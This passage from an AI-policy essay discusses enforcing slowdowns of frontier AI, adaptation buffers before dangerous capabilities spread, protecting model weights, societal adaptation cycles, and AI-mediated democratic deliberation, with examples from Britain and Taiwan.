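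A slowdown may also be hard to enforce. A waiting period concerns what researchers do inside a company, and Amodei acknowledges that using AI to improve AI covers a broad range of work, from making chips run more efficiently to building a whole successor. A company could let a new model correct errors in its research code and call this maintenance. Evaluators would need records from every frontier company showing which model did which work.

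### Using the time before a capability spreads

Society can also gain time by preparing faster. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes "adaptation buffers". When a dangerous capability first appears, only a few companies can afford to build it, but the cost falls, and within a few years many others can too. The buffer is the time in between. Toner argues that trying to keep the capability in a few hands forever would require increasingly intrusive controls. She would instead have society start preparing, as soon as the capability appears, for the day when almost anyone can use it.

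If a new model could help novices make a virus, for example, governments would use the buffer to set up early detection of outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, so they would be useful even if the model proved less dangerous than its developer feared.

Claude Mythos began such a countdown for hacking when Anthropic's staff started using it in February 2026. If other developers are 6 to 12 months behind, comparable ability would spread between August 2026 and February 2027. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cybersecurity agency reported from September suggests that defenders should not count on a longer buffer, though it doesn't prove that open models had caught up with Mythos.

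Slowing frontier development delays the start of a countdown but does not lengthen one that has already begun. Developers can lengthen it by preventing the theft of model weights and by stopping rivals from training models on a strong model's answers. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore more valuable than Lifland's estimate of two or three days suggests, because the company meant to spend much of it protecting weights. If better security kept a stolen copy out of circulation for six months, defenders would gain six months.

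For hacking, the best measure of success would be the share of serious flaws that people had fixed by the time a freely available model could find them. In May, that share was still small among the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. AI tools that write and test patches, along with money for maintainers, could raise it without slowing any AI developer.

A buffer offers little protection from a model that is dangerous to its own developer, because that danger begins as soon as the model exists, before anyone else has had time to prepare.

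### Making society adapt faster

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm that results from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. It describes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For example, criminals can clone a person's voice to ask relatives for money. Companies that sell voice software could avoid some of this fraud by verifying their customers. Banks could defend against the rest by holding large, unusual transfers for a day, and a compensation fund could repay the victims.

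Bernardi and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle in which society assesses the risks, works out possible responses and implements them. A country that completes this cycle faster depends less on developers' restraint. For fraud, for example, it could measure progress by tracking losses per attempt. If attempts tripled but total losses stayed the same, adaptation would be working.

AI can also help people reach agreement in less time. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Small groups gave their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. Members criticized the leading draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups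 were less divided after the discussion. A mediator that works in minutes could serve thousands of groups at once, which human mediators could not do.

Taiwan has used similar methods to make a law. In March 2024 about 450 citizens discussed fraudulent online advertisements in small video groups. Software moderated the conversations and helped summarize them. In July the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers. Four months is very fast, but almost everyone opposes fraud. A harder test would be a question on which people's interests conflict, such as whether AI companies should pay for lost jobs.

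Faster agreement is useful only if people really agree. An AI mediator chooses which wording to put before the group, and millions of people might use the same mediator. To check this, organizers could have some groups deliberate without AI and compare the results. They could also ask participants a year later, including those who lost the argument, whether they still support the outcome.

In the earlier example of a country that needed six years, halving the time to reach agreement would save six months, and halving the time for lawmaking would save eighteen months. Some delays in real laws also look avoidable. If the European Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models as soon as they applied, the EU would have saved a year. That is almost three times the 126 days that a 60-day wait might add before superintelligence.
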